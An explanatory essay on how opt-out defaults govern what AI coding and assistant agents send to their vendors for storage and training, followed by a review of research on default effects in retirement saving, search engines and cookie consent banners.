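# Opt-out defaults and the safety of deployed AI agents

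## What do AI agents send to their makers, and what does a default setting control?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act on a user's behalf. It may read files, run commands or operate a web browser, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and GitHub Copilot work on software. Google's Gemini can place orders and book taxis through the apps on a phone. While working, an agent handles material that its user may never have meant to show anyone, such as source code, emails, or pages from a website where the user has logged in. Settings in each product determine how much of this material the vendor (the company that makes the agent and runs its servers) may keep and reuse.

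Many of those settings share data with the vendor by default. Users can change them, and careful users will. But the safety of deployed agents across all users depends on the settings people actually have, and anyone who never opens the settings menu keeps the defaults.

### What the model needs and what the vendor also collects

The language model that does an agent's reasoning usually runs in a data centre, because it is too large for a laptop. The agent can be a fairly small program on the user's machine. According to *Data usage*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the program runs locally and sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. If a programmer asks why a test fails, the agent opens the test file and copies its text into the next prompt, because the model can only work on text it receives. A cloud agent therefore cannot answer without sending some data,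 whatever the user's privacy settings.

Data can be sent to a company without being stored, though. Apple handles the requests it can on the device and sends harder ones to a server system called Private Cloud Compute. According to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*, Apple says the system uses the data only to fulfil the request and that Apple itself has no access to it.

How much data leaves the user's machine also depends on where the agent works. Claude Code on a laptop sends what enters the conversation. If a user starts a session in the web version, Anthropic copies the whole repository (the project's folder and the history of every change to it) to a virtual machine on its servers, because the agent works there. The user has asked for that copy, whereas two other coding agents, Grok Build and ZCode, uploaded whole projects by default.

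Claude Code also sends data that the model does not need. It sends Anthropic operational measurements such as response times and usage patterns, without code or file paths, and it sends error logs to Sentry, an outside error-tracking service. It sends both unless the user sets a configuration variable to stop them. Other data is sent only if the user acts. The `/feedback` command sends the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. After some sessions, the program asks whether Anthropic may look at the transcript, and it uploads nothing unless the user picks "Yes". When customers reach the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, the measurements and error logs are normally off by default, so the agent evidently works without them.

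### One file from reading to deletion

When an agent reads a configuration file that contains a company's database password, the file is still only on the user's disk. The agent then sends the text to the vendor, encrypted, as part of a prompt. Claude Code also saves a plain-text transcript of each session to the user's disk and keeps it for 30 days by default, which creates a second local copy of the text.

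For individual users, Anthropic keeps coding sessions for 30 days if the user disallows training and for five years if the user allows it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* adds that the five-year copy is kept in the training pipeline in de-identified form.

People may read the stored text. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (October 2026 version), human reviewers, including some who work for outside contractors, look at a subset of chats. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to contractors, but this does little to protect a password in the text itself. Google asks users not to enter confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see.

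Training is a separate step in which the vendor uses the text to adjust the model's internal numbers. It is the hardest step to undo. When an Anthropic user turns training off, Anthropic excludes both old and new sessions from future training, but the data stays in training runs already under way and in finished models.

Companies may keep some conversations after users delete them. Anthropic removes a deleted conversation from its back-end systems within 30 days, but it may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the company's rules. If reviewers have already seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years even if the user deletes it.

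A typical "improve the model" switch controls whether the vendor may train on a user's data. It affects how long the data is kept only where the vendor has tied retention to training, as Anthropic has. When the switch is off, the agent still sends code from the user's laptop to the vendor.

### Default, opt-out, opt-in and active choice

A pop-up that Anthropic showed its users in 2025 illustrates the basic concepts. Until then, the company had trained on consumer conversations only with the user's explicit agreement. On 28 August, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced new terms for the Free, Pro and Max plans. The terms covered chats and Claude Code coding sessions, and introduced a five-year retention period for users who allowed training. The Verge's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (Field, 2025) described a screen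 with a big black "Accept" button. Below it, a line in smaller print about using chats and coding sessions to train models sat next to a toggle already set to "On". The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* also reported a faint "Not now" button.

A default is the setting that applies when the user does nothing. Here the default was "On", so anyone who pressed "Accept" without changing the toggle got that setting. A feature that stays on until the user turns it off is opt-out. If the toggle had started at "Off", the same screen would have been opt-in. An active choice has no default. For that, the screen would have shown "Allow" and "Don't allow" as equal buttons, with neither selected, and the user would have had to pick one to continue.

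Anthropic presented the change as "giving users the choice to allow their data to be used". The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) instead says that conversations train the model by default unless the user opts out. The screen partly supports both descriptions. Existing users had until 8 October 2025 to respond, and after that they had to make a selection before they could continue using Claude. A person who stayed away was not enrolled. But users could respond by pressing "Accept" once, and anyone who did so without reading the small print agreed to training and to five years of storage. Because Anthropic had switched the toggle on in advance, this was an opt-out default even though users had to click, and Stanford's wording is more exact. The Decoder went further and called the screen a dark pattern, an interface design that steers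 or misleads people into choices they would not otherwise make.

Anthropic's current documentation still describes training as the user's choice. It states that the company trains on data from individual accounts "when this setting is on" but does not specify whether the setting is on by default.

### The defaults at GitHub, OpenAI and Google

GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, announced a similar change for Copilot in March 2026. Since 24 April, it has trained its models on "interaction data" from individuals on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out. GitHub uses the term broadly to include prompts and accompanying code snippets, suggestions the user accepted or edited, code around the cursor, comments, file names, repository structure, how the user navigates the repository, and ratings. Business and Enterprise plans are exempt, as are repositories owned by enterprises.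 People who had already turned off the setting for sharing data for product improvement remain opted out.

GitHub justified the approach by saying that it "aligns with established industry practices" and that a year of training on interaction data from Microsoft's own employees had led programmers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. The gain seems plausible, though GitHub published no figures for it. It is a reason to want the data, but it doesn't settle whether the setting should be on or off by default.

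GitHub does not train on private code "at rest", meaning code in storage, but snippets that Copilot processes while the owner is working in a private repository count as interaction data. The configuration file with the password is therefore excluded while it is only stored, but may become training material once it is open in the editor. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) summarises terms under which a user who does not opt out also grants GitHub's affiliates, including Microsoft, a licence over inputs and outputs. GitHub says it will not give the data to outside model providers for their own training.

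OpenAI's switch is called "Improve the model for everyone", and it is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. OpenAI may still use some data after a user turns it off. Codex has a separate setting, "Include environments", which controls whether further context from the user's coding environments can be used for training, and neither the ChatGPT switch nor OpenAI's privacy portal changes it. If a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. It may also use content from sessions in Daybreak, a restricted-access programme for more sensitive work, whether the switch is on or off.

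Google's equivalent setting, "Keep activity", controls both training and access to Gemini's abilities as an agent. While it is on, Google saves the user's chats, trains on them and lets reviewers read some of them to improve its services. TechRadar's *From chatterbox to archive* reported in February 2024 that Gemini's activity setting was on by default, and Google still tells users in its current notice to turn it off if they do not want reviewers to read their future chats for that purpose. Gemini can carry out tasks in a remote browser only while "Keep activity" is on, and turning it off disconnects Google Workspace, where a user's email and documents are. A person who wants Gemini's main agent features therefore has to accept the training use too. Google uses audio, live video and shared screens to improve its services only if the user turns that on.

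| Vendor and setting | While the setting is on | After the user turns it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, "Help improve Claude" | Trains on chats and coding sessions; keeps them for up to five years | No future training on old or new sessions; 30-day retention |
| GitHub, Copilot training setting | Trains on interaction data | Collection for training stops from that point; Copilot still processes code to run |
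| OpenAI, "Improve the model for everyone" | May train on conversations | No training on new conversations; saved chats stay in the history |
| Google, "Keep activity" | Trains on saved activity; deletes it after 18 months unless the user picks another period | No training on future chats; 72-hour retention; remote-browser tasks unavailable |

The most systematic survey of such policies is *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford (2025). They collected 28 documents that govern the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They started from each company's main privacy policy, followed its links, and opened new accounts to see the notices shown at sign-up. Team members coded the texts by hand, using a scheme drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second member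 checked each coding. They concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default, including Anthropic, which switched to that default in August 2025.

The evidence for Amazon, one of the six companies, is slightly weaker than that headline suggests. Amazon's written policies do not mention training on chats, and the study's own table marks the company "Not Specified". The researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface, which tells users that Amazon may review and retain their interactions to improve its services, including its AI models. The study also covers only what companies write about their chatbots, so it does not measure what any agent sends. The researchers had to piece together OpenAI's practices from six documents, and a user who wants to know what a default permits faces the same search.

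### Why business customers get the opposite default

King and colleagues found that the training default applies only to consumer products. Companies typically exclude business customers' data, creating what the researchers call a "two-tiered system" in which paying customers have privacy by default. The distinction depends on the kind of contract, not simply on payment, since individuals who pay for ChatGPT Plus, Claude Max or Copilot Pro+ still get the consumer terms. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* treats organisations as opted out unless they explicitly opt in, and GitHub points to the data protection agreements that govern its organisational accounts.

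Vendors say little about why they treat organisations and individual subscribers differently, but the likely reason is bargaining power. An organisation has staff who read the terms, owes confidentiality to clients and funders, and can forbid a product. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, for example, approves Copilot for university code only under the Business or Enterprise licences that the university manages. Staff may not use a personal plan on that code unless they have turned AI training off and obtained written approval in advance. An individual subscriber has no comparable bargaining power, and the consumer default generally still applies when an employee opens work files from a personal account.

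The business default covers only training, so business customers' data can still be stored. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs of its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, to be stored for at least 30 days on every platform, including for commercial customers, so that Anthropic can detect misuse that only shows up across many requests. Organisations that had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing must accept the storage or stay with older models, though Anthropic is offering eligible customers a temporary exemption.

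## How large are default effects, and do they last?

When a vendor turns training on by default, it collects data from people who would have agreed anyway and from people who would have refused but never change the setting. The default effect is how many more people end up with an option when it is the default than when it is not. Most of the evidence on its size comes from retirement saving, health care, shopping and energy use. Defaults in those fields often change the outcome for a large share of people, but the size of the effect varies widely. One of the best-known effects shrank considerably when economists followed people for several years.

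### Why people keep a preset option

The simplest reason defaults have an effect is that keeping one takes no work, while changing it takes at least a click and sometimes much more. Chile once let people decline to become organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and describes two other causes. The first is endorsement, in which people may take the default as advice because they assume its designer had their interests in mind. The paper cites a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the designer. The second is endowment, in which people may feel that they already own the preset option, so giving it up feels like a loss. In another study the paper cites, merely labelling a policy as the status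 quo made it more attractive.

Many people keep a default because they never consider the setting, which looks the same from the outside as avoiding the effort of changing it. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in its model of how people choose a search engine. In the model, a switching cost stops people who have thought about changing but find the gain too small for the trouble, while inattentive people stay put even if they would strongly prefer the alternative. An off switch that is easier to reach helps people who find the menus a nuisance, but those who have never thought about the setting need a prompt.

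*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments and found no support for the idea that nudges become weaker or stronger when people are told that the nudge is meant to steer them. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open, and defaults are the best-known kind. However, a few research teams produced most of the experiments, and publication bias may have shaped the result.

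Default effects seem to depend on how long people take to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments, one of them preregistered and with a nationally representative sample. Defaults had a larger advantage when people decided quickly, and a trivial advantage or none when they took longer. This fits the idea that defaults mainly influence people who are not really weighing the options.

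### The average effect and the spread around it

Jachimowicz and colleagues carried out the standard meta-analysis of defaults, which statistically pools earlier studies. They included studies that compared opt-out and opt-in versions of a choice. They excluded studies that compared a default only with a forced choice, so their average does not measure the difference between those two. Their search ended in May 2017 and produced 58 datasets with 73,675 participants, 41,952 of whom came from a single dataset.

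The average effect, measured as Cohen's d, was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Adjusting for datasets that came from the same study or article lowered the average only to 0.63.

To turn d into shares of people, suppose that everyone has some inclination towards an option, that these inclinations form a bell curve, and that people above a threshold take the option. A default lifts everyone by d standard deviations. If a share p₀ takes the option without the default, the share with it is

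p₁ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + d),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 10% take an option unaided, the threshold sits 1.28 standard deviations above the average person. A default worth 0.68 reduces that distance to 0.60, and about 27% of people now clear it. With the ends of the confidence interval, the result is 23% or 33%. For an option that splits people more evenly, the same effect separates 37% from 63%.

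For yes-or-no choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues computed d with an arcsine formula, 2 arcsin√p₁ − 2 arcsin√p₀. On that scale, a d of 0.68 corresponds to a rise in uptake from 10% to about 38%, much larger than the bell curve implies. The raw difference in uptake is a safer guide. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the default raised uptake by 27 percentage points on average.

Many of the results were far from that average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning that fewer people took the option when it was the default. I², an estimate of the share of variation between results that is not due to sampling chance, was 98%.

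The size of default effects varied partly by type of decision. Effects were stronger for decisions about buying a product or service and weaker for environmental decisions. Similarly, the meta-analysis *The Nudging Effect of Default Options* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that defaults worked better for money decisions than for health or environmental ones. It also found that they worked better in Western cultures than in Eastern ones.

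To examine the causes, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how far each study's design relied on ease, endorsement and endowment. Designs that looked more like a recommendation had larger effects, with d rising by 0.32 for each point on a scale from 0 to 2. Presenting the default as the existing state of affairs added 0.31, although that result became marginal under a different statistical method. Ease made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence against effort as a cause because few of the studies made switching hard in the way Chile did. With all these factors in the model, I² was still 92%, so most of the variation remains unexplained, and a designer cannot predict much about a particular default from the average d of 0.68.

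### What publication bias does to the estimate

A meta-analysis will overstate an effect if researchers publish successes but not failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this with a method called trim and fill, which plots effects against their precision and adds hypothetical studies until the plot is symmetrical. Bias usually shows up as missing studies with weak results, but here the method added eight studies with strong results, raising the average to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not bother to report another replication of a strong effect. Such checks are unreliable when results vary as much as these do, and Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution about their own.

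A broader dispute began in 2022 over *The effectiveness of nudging*, in which Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudges, with some 2.1 million participants. They first reported an average effect of d = 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43, and an average of 0.62 for defaults. They saw signs of publication bias and calculated that the overall average would fall to 0.31 if the bias was moderate and to 0.08 if it was severe. But they considered severe bias only partly supported, and kept the average that was not adjusted for bias as their main result.

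*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that doesn't require deciding in advance how bad the bias is. The method combines models that estimate how likely results of different strengths are to be published with models that track how effects grow as studies become less precise. It gives most weight to the models that best predict the data. The average effect fell to 0.04, with an interval of 0.00 to 0.14.

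The correction affected some kinds of nudge more than others. For nudges that provide information, the data favoured an average effect of zero by about 34 to 1. Mertens and colleagues group defaults under "structure", with changes to the range of options and to their consequences. For that group, Maier and colleagues got a corrected average of 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43. The data fitted a zero and a non-zero average about equally well. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.23 and the data favoured a non-zero average by about three to one. They published no separate figure for defaults.

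Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 for nudges in general. They exempt defaults from their conclusion, but their only support is the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the exemption adds no new evidence. One of their corrections, trim and fill, lowered the average for nudges in general to 0.08 but had raised the average for defaults. Research on defaults therefore does seem to differ from research on nudges in general, though trim and fill is a crude method.

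The table sets the uncorrected estimates for defaults beside the corrected ones for structure nudges, using the bell-curve conversion. One row comes from *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, a 2023 meta-analysis with only 14 default effects. ("Sludge" is friction that makes a choice harder.)

| Estimate | d (95% interval) | 10% uptake becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues | 0.68 (0.53 to 0.83) | 27% |
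| Defaults, Mertens and colleagues | 0.62 | 25% |
| Defaults, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* | 0.58 (0.17 to 1.00) | 24% |
| Structure nudges, most precise estimates, Maier and colleagues | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) | 15% |
| Structure nudges, all estimates, Maier and colleagues | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 12% |

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises these corrections because the models behind the near-zero averages assume that true effects are spread symmetrically. Yet 91% of the observed effects are positive, which fits a symmetrical curve centred near zero only if researchers left a great many negative results unpublished. Another possibility is that most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. The data alone cannot show which explanation is right. A method that uses only the positive results and corrects them for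 selection gives an average of 0.37, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.60. This average excludes nudges that backfire, so it is too optimistic as a forecast for an untested nudge.

Data Colada, a blog on research methods, rejects both the raw and the corrected averages as meaningless because they combine studies that have too little in common. Collins (2022), in *How big is the effect of a nudge?*, illustrates the problem with two results on organ donation. Austria presumes consent, and 99.98% of people count as consenting, while in Germany, where people have to register, 12% had done so. In another study, people applying for a driving licence saw messages urging them to register as donors. The best message brought in about 30% more donors than the control, but that was fewer than one extra donor per thousand people who saw it.

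Collins also observes that large, believable effects tend to occur where the measured outcome is close to the intervention. The Austrian figure counts people whom the law presumes to have consented, and the difference is much smaller when researchers count actual donations. A default can therefore be very effective at fixing a setting without greatly changing what happens afterwards.

Newer work still finds a small average effect for nudges. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, a working paper listed in New Economics Papers (2025), pools earlier meta-analyses and finds a corrected mean effect of 0.063, again with a lot of unexplained variation. Trials by government nudge units also produced small effects. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, DellaVigna and Linos found that nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points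 in academic papers but by only 1.4 points in 126 trials by two such units. However, DellaVigna and Linos left out interventions that changed a default, so their comparison cannot show whether the effects reported in studies of defaults are as inflated.

The published average effects of defaults, around 0.6, are probably too high, because researchers faced the same pressures to report success. An average near zero is also hard to believe, because some defaults have changed many people's choices outside the lab. Studies that follow the same people over time are more useful than another pooled average, because they also show what happens after the first choice.

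### Retirement saving over several years

Default effects became well known through research on retirement saving. Many American employers offer a 401(k), an account into which employees pay part of their salary, often with a matching contribution from the employer. Under automatic enrolment, new employees contribute unless they opt out. Under auto-escalation, their contribution also rises each year, usually by 1% of income until it reaches a cap, unless they decline the increases. Early studies found that automatic enrolment greatly increased the share of employees who contributed.

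Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, asked how much more people end up saving. They studied nine firms that introduced one or both of these defaults between 2005 and 2011. Each firm applied its new rule only to people who joined after a certain date, which created a natural experiment. Choi and colleagues compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. For each person, they calculated the balance that would have built up in that job at a steady 5% return, net of withdrawals. They converted that balance into the constant saving rate that would have produced it.

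A calculation in the style of the early studies gives an average gain of 2.6 percentage points of income. It assumes that people carry on as they did in their first year, that 85% accept the annual increases, and that no one withdraws money. When Choi and colleagues replaced these assumptions with what employees actually did, the gain was 0.6 points. Both figures are estimates for the same policies, so the difference does not show that an effect of 2.6 points shrank over time. By type of policy, the gain was 0.6 points for automatic enrolment alone, 0.2 for auto-escalation on top of existing enrolment, and 0.8 for firms that introduced both at once.

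Choi and colleagues give four reasons for the small result. One is that employees who had to sign up for themselves caught up with those the firm enrolled automatically. They raised their contributions faster, and would have made most of the scheduled increases anyway. Choi and colleagues cite an analysis of 46 plans by Choukhmane, who found that among workers who stayed with their employer, automatic enrolment stopped adding to total contributions after the first year.

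Many employees also refused the increases. Across 21 plans, 43% of those still employed accepted the increase on the first scheduled date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. These figures count anyone who opted out and later opted back in as accepting from then on, so the decline isn't just a result of treating refusals as permanent. The older figure of 85% came from a study that mostly recorded opt-outs made before the first increase was due, so it missed people who opted out just as the increase was about to take effect.

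The remaining reasons concern what happens when people leave a job, which they often do. In plans with automatic features run by Vanguard, a large investment company, 29% of new employees had left the firm within one year and 52% within three. Some employers let staff keep the matching contributions only after several years, so people who leave early forfeit money. In the firms that Choi and colleagues studied, departing employees cashed out 42% of balances. Forfeitures and cash-outs both undo part of what the default achieved, although neither involves anyone rejecting it.

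The sample of nine firms is small, and acceptance rates were higher elsewhere. At Vanguard, they were 63%, 63% and 60% after one, two and three years. In OregonSaves, a state retirement programme, 47% of previously passive savers accepted their first increase. Choi and colleagues think the scheduled dates may have been more noticeable to employees in their sample. When they assumed Vanguard's acceptance rates, the gain rose to 0.9 points for auto-escalation alone and 1.1 for the two defaults together, both still far below the early projections.

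### Two months with a different search engine

Savings balances reflect job changes and withdrawals as well as whether people kept the default. Allcott and colleagues could observe the search engine setting itself from day to day. In March and April 2024 they recruited American desktop users through Prolific, a survey platform, and 2,354 people installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met all the conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of participants used Google at the start.

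A survey required one randomly chosen group to make an active choice of default search engine and guided them through the settings. Only 1.2% of the Google users switched to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, so the default had been keeping very few of them from the search engine they said they wanted. Of the much smaller number who started on Bing, 14% chose Google.

The researchers offered another group of 136 Google users $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. After the two days, the researchers gave them no further payment for using Bing and no instructions about switching back. The table shows Bing's share of searches among those who accepted and across the whole group.

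| Time | Among those who took the payment | Whole group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During the two paid days | 100% | 73% |
| After one week | 66% | 50% |
| After two weeks | 60% | 44% |
| After two months | 46% | 40% |

A third of the searches went back to users' previous search engine within a week, and the decline then slowed. After two months, about two in five people were still using Bing, which almost nobody had picked when asked. When the researchers asked some of them why at the end of the study, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing.

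People can come to like what a default gives them. Allcott and colleagues paid another group to use Bing for two weeks and then had them make an active choice. Of those who had switched, 33% kept Bing, although hardly anyone chose it in the active-choice group, which had not tried it first. So a user who stays with a default after some months may have learned that it suits her.

The prompted group also helps to isolate inattention. After two months, it made 22% of its searches on Bing, against 40% in the unprompted group. Part of this gap arises because fewer people in the prompted group had moved to Bing in the first place. Among those who did move, the share was 35% in the prompted group and 46% in the unprompted group. The prompted users had also spent longer with Bing during the paid period, which should have made them more inclined to stay. The remaining gap therefore suggests that some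 people in the unprompted group would have gone back to Google if someone had asked.

From these differences Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users are permanently inattentive, with an interval of 20% to 41%. The other users notice the choice with a probability of 82% in any two-week period. The estimated switching cost is less than half a cent. A simplified version of their model shows how a default decays. Let φ be the share who never pay attention, π the chance that anyone else does so in a given fortnight, and s the share of attentive people who prefer the new default. After t fortnights the share still using it is

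φ + (1 − φ)[s + (1 − s)(1 − π)ᵗ].

With their estimates of φ and π, and with s set at 18% so that the curve ends at the observed 46%, the formula gives 69% after one week and 56% after two. In the experiment, the figures were 66% and 60%. The curve has this shape because people differ. Those who object and notice leave early, and almost none of those who remain will leave later.

Many users are close to indifferent between Google and Bing, since a payment of $1 was enough to give Bing a 31% share for two weeks. But Allcott and colleagues reject the explanation that the effect lasts because users sensibly ignore a choice that hardly matters to them. If people paid attention whenever the stakes were high enough, users with a strong preference for Google would have gone back on their own, and the group without a prompt would have ended up close to the group with one.

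The participants were younger, better educated and better paid than American adults in general, and 136 is a small number for estimating a decay curve. The experiment may also understate how persistent a default can be. Participants changed the setting themselves, following instructions, and saw the result whenever they searched, so they knew that the default had changed and how to change it back. Someone who never learned that the setting existed would have less to remind them that they could change it.

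### When defaults fade and when they hold

A default effect is the difference between people who were given a default and people who were not, so it can shrink when either group changes. In the retirement plans, much of the change came from people without the default, who wanted to save and eventually did. In the search experiment, by contrast, Google users in the control group kept making about 1% of their searches on Bing, because few of them wanted it. A default that speeds up something people would eventually do is likely to lose much of its effect over time. If hardly anyone would seek out the option, the effect can shrink only as people who were given it by default switch away.

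Whether people leave a default depends partly on what staying requires. Auto-escalation takes more of employees' pay at each date, and in the 21 plans acceptance fell every time. Staying with Bing required nothing new after the first day, and its share in the whole group settled after about four weeks. Vanguard's acceptance rates were nearly flat, however, which shows that people can also stay with an escalating default, perhaps because employees there notice the dates less. People can also stay because leaving would cost them money. Britain raised its default pension contribution from 2% to 5% and then 8% of income without a significant increase in opt-outs, but anyone who left also gave up an employer contribution that had grown from 1% to 3%.

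Making a default easy to reverse does little by itself to weaken its effect. In the search experiment, switching took almost no effort, yet people stayed with an engine they would not have chosen. This is consistent with the weak result for ease in the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, although neither study tested a setting that was hard to find or change. Fewer clicks would not have helped the people who had forgotten, but a prompt would have helped some of them.

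The timing of a choice screen also matters. Allcott and colleagues simulated several policies for the American desktop search market. Showing a choice screen when people first install Chrome would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, since most people would pick the name they know. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 points, but would leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 per person per year, because many who strongly prefer Google would stay with Bing. If browsers started with Bing and showed a choice screen later, Google's share would fall by 15 points and users would be about as well off as they are now.

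## Do people change privacy settings they did not choose?

People mostly do not change privacy settings they did not choose. In studies of cookie banners, activity logs and website settings, many people keep whatever the designer preset, and reversing the preset can reverse the result. Leaving a setting unchanged is therefore poor evidence of what someone wants. When accepting and refusing are equally easy, many people accept tracking and many refuse it.

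### Consent boxes

*Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (Johnson, Bellman and Lohse, 2002) reports two early experiments on members of an online survey panel. Just after participants answered a questionnaire about health, the researchers asked for permission to contact them about more surveys. The choice was real, but the stakes were low, and the participants were already volunteers.

In Johnson and colleagues' first experiment, 277 people each saw one of four checkboxes, which varied in wording and in whether the box was already ticked. When an empty box stood next to "Notify me about more health surveys", 48.2% ticked it. When an empty box stood next to "Do NOT notify me about more health surveys", 96.3% left it empty and so agreed to be contacted. That gap of 48 percentage points combines the effect of the wording with the effect of the default. When the "Do NOT notify me" box was already ticked,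 69.2% unticked it, so most people in that group did not simply skip the question.

The second experiment separated the effect of wording from that of the default by giving 235 people "Yes" and "No" buttons, with one answer or neither preselected. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,920 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The table shows the share who agreed to be contacted.

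| Wording and preset | Johnson and colleagues | Chandrashekar and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Notify me", preset to refuse | 59.9% | 88.6% |
| "Notify me", no preset | 88.5% | 93.4% |
| "Notify me", preset to agree | 89.2% | 93.1% |
| "Do NOT notify me", preset to refuse | 44.2% | 33.6% |
| "Do NOT notify me", no preset | 70.8% | 25.3% |
| "Do NOT notify me", preset to agree | 76.9% | 27.6% |

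In the original study, agreement was about 30 percentage points higher when the preset answer was to agree than when it was to refuse, under either wording. People given no preset answered much like those whose preset was to agree, so the preset to refuse had kept many willing people off the list.

The replication found no overall default effect, with 60.5% agreeing under opt-out and 61.1% under opt-in. One likely reason is that almost everyone wanted more surveys, so a default had little room to increase agreement. Wording made a much larger difference, but the low figures for "Do NOT notify me" probably include mistakes. The page had just asked whether participants would be interested in being notified, so anyone who answered that question by clicking "Yes" counted as refusing. The same participants did show a default effect on a hypothetical organ donation form, where 73.5% agreed under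 opt-out and 62.5% under opt-in. The 2002 result is therefore weak support for a large default effect on consent in general, and field studies of tracking are better evidence.

### Cookie banners

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep track of what is in a shopping basket, while others let advertisers recognise the same person on many sites. European law requires consent for the second kind, which is why so many websites show consent banners.

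Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested banner designs on a German shopping website. They logged the clicks of 82,890 visitors, who learned about the study only after they had responded to the banner or ignored it for 30 seconds. In one design, each category of cookies had its own checkbox. Among visitors who submitted a choice, 83.55% accepted every category when the boxes were ticked in advance, compared with 0.16% when the boxes were empty.

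However, most visitors submitted nothing. Among all visitors who saw a banner with checkboxes, about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when they were empty. These smaller percentages describe the site's whole audience, so they measure a preset's effect on a population better than the larger ones, which describe only people who respond to banners.

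Logs from the consent-banner company Cookiebot showed a similar pattern on 2,000 websites. Visitors accepted all cookie categories 98.84% of the time when the boxes were already ticked and 5.59% of the time when they were empty. Cookiebot did not assign the designs at random, but its figures make it unlikely that the German shop was a special case.

Because the boxes started empty, the 0.16% understates how many visitors were willing to accept cookies. When the same shop showed equally prominent "Accept" and "Decline" buttons, a considerable number accepted. Utz and colleagues suggest that people who are fairly comfortable with cookies won't make the effort to enable them one by one. Pre-ticked boxes have the opposite problem and overstate how many people are willing.

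Many websites have used consent pop-ups that favour acceptance. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined pop-ups on 680 popular British sites. They found optional boxes ticked in advance on 56.2% of the sites and no "reject all" button on 50.1%. They then ran a field experiment in which 40 people in the United States installed a browser extension that added pop-ups to the websites they visited. Moving "reject all" off the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Participants ended 93.1% of their interactions on the first screen.

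That sample was small and consisted mostly of students. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) used a similar extension with 563 American users. It tested six designs, first on 20 assigned websites and then during a week of ordinary browsing. With all the options visible and no nudge, participants accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% during ordinary browsing.

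Hiding "reject all" behind a settings button cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points on the assigned sites and 9.4 points in ordinary browsing. Acceptance rose by only 8 and 5 points, respectively, because some people closed the banner or chose individual categories instead. Hiding "accept all" had a much larger effect, lowering acceptance by 46 and 43 points. The extra click discouraged both choices, but it stopped more people from accepting than from rejecting because more of them had wanted to accept.

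People report customising their cookie choices more often than studies observe them doing it. In a 2024 survey by Bitkom Research, cited in *Senseful Consense* (2026), 33% of about 1,000 internet users said they customise their choices. When Nouwens and colleagues recorded actual choices, participants consented to a specific selection 1.3% of the time. On the neutral banner of Farronato and colleagues, the figure was 3%. The studies covered different groups of people, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of ten times or more.

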